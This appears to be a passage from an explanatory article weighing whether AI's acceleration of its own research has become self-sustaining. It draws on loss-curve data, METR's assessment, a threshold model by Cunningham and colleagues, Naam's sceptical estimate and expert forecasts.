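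The reverse seems to have happened since February. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss data break their trend while two capability indices, the ECI and the MCI, do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve there.

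The measurement may also be flawed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, and the length of a piece affects how hard it is to predict. If the scores aren't corrected for this, they could overstate or understate early progress. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Even if the acceleration in loss is real, AI systems doing research need not be the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. This would have let the company apply two years of ordinary human research at once, and use chips it had not been able to use well before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition.

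METR's two lines fit this explanation reasonably well. They imply that loss fell by about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, or a little under 0.05 a year. The recent pace is about three times that average, rather than seven times. If OpenAI is working through a backlog, loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is used up, but if AI is finding the improvements, loss should keep falling as fast or faster. Ten months of data are not enough to tell which is happening.

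### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

OpenAI and Anthropic are also hiring people and buying chips, so faster progress does not show that the speed-up could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether it would continue if those inputs stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three factors:

return to research × research effort gained per point of ability × points of ability gained from better algorithms > 1

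The return to research is r in the growth equation. They set r to 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.

The last factor is how much AI ability improves as algorithms become more efficient. A comparison of models' scores and training compute suggests that ability rises by about 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 7 points each time compute triples. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

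They have almost no direct evidence about the middle factor, which is how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point, so they calculate how large it would have to be for AI progress to sustain itself. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

One pass through the loop shows why. When algorithmic efficiency triples, AI gets about 7 points better. If each point adds 15% to research effort, a 7-point gain almost triples it. With a return of 1, this extra effort is roughly enough to triple efficiency again in the same time, even though discoveries have become harder. If each point adds less than 15%, the next tripling takes longer.

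They then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. If AI gave no benefit at the start of that period and made researchers four times as productive by the end, as the company's staff reported, productivity rose by about 9% per point, which was too little for the loop to sustain itself.

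### Why the 9% could be wrong

The fourfold gain is self-reported and describes only the work people do, which is just part of research. Both points suggest that the true figure was below 9%.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in the highest published estimate, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and the loop exceeds it. If efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs, fixed compute would raise the threshold instead.

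An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent increase. Suppose that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would be 9% per point, but the gain would have risen from 6% per point to 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point probably is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

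Their paper is dated 15 September 2026, so it could not use the evidence from November. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to average a 15% gain per point over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a higher gain in October, 12-fold, but that figure came from an emoji poll, and the internal model they were using was presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer evidence makes it more likely that the loop is close to the threshold, but it doesn't show that the loop has crossed it.

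### Naam's lower estimate

Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he thinks each step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration.

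Naam refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures make the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. If Naam's disagreement were entirely about how much each point of AI ability adds to research productivity, each point would add about 1.5% to 3%. Over the same 16 points, AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That is close to the lower estimates of how much AI helped engineers in early 2026, so Naam's conclusion is not unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

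It is harder to reconcile with METR's assessment. A loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies the progress from hiring and new chips, as in Yudkowsky's examples with k below 1. The table shows how much faster progress would eventually be if the loop's strength stayed the same and staff and chips kept growing at their old pace.

| Strength of the loop | Research gained per ECI point | Eventual pace of progress |
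|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Naam's lower figure) | 1.5% | 1.1 times as fast |
| 0.2 (Naam's higher figure) | 3% | 1.25 times as fast |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% | 2.3 times as fast |
| 0.9 | 14% | 10 times as fast |
| 1 | 15% | keeps accelerating |

By METR's central estimates, AI's help alone has made Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.44. By Naam's figures, AI could have made it at most 1.25 times as fast. Both could be right if the speed-up is temporary, for instance because AI has just become good enough to make many easy improvements. METR could also have given AI too much of the credit. If neither is the case, Naam's estimate looks too low.

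The table also shows that METR's result does not establish the strong conclusion. A loop well below the threshold could about double the pace of progress, as long as the companies kept hiring and buying chips. Near the threshold, though, a small change in the loop's strength makes a large difference to the pace. Raising the strength from 0.56 to 0.9 would take progress from about twice its old pace to ten times.

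Naam published his essay on 27 September, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record, so his remark about the absence of acceleration is out of date in at least one respect. He admits that he could be wrong and that the question needs better data. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remains agnostic because Naam's case rests on many assumptions. Smith also doubts that the dispute matters much, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. Even if he is right about 2040, it matters a great deal to anyone preparing for such an AI whether it arrives in two years or fourteen.

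### What forecasters expect

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Those estimates now look low. ECI scores have risen roughly in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so if METR is right about Anthropic, the company's effective compute was already growing twice as fast little more than a year after the study. That is still short of a tripling, and it covers only one leading company rather than the whole industry.

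Expectations were still modest much more recently. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Someone could agree with him and still doubt the strong conclusion, since the successor might be only slightly better, or take longer to build than the last one. Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures for how much research AI does, and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the research will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

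Cotra makes the strongest claim: if AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. As the table suggests, this extrapolation depends heavily on whether the loop is above the threshold or only near it, and METR's data can't distinguish between the two.

Even Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which is a reason not to dismiss these dates just because they are early. But forecasters may not be underestimating AI's ability to speed up its own development without more people or chips, which nobody has yet been able to observe.
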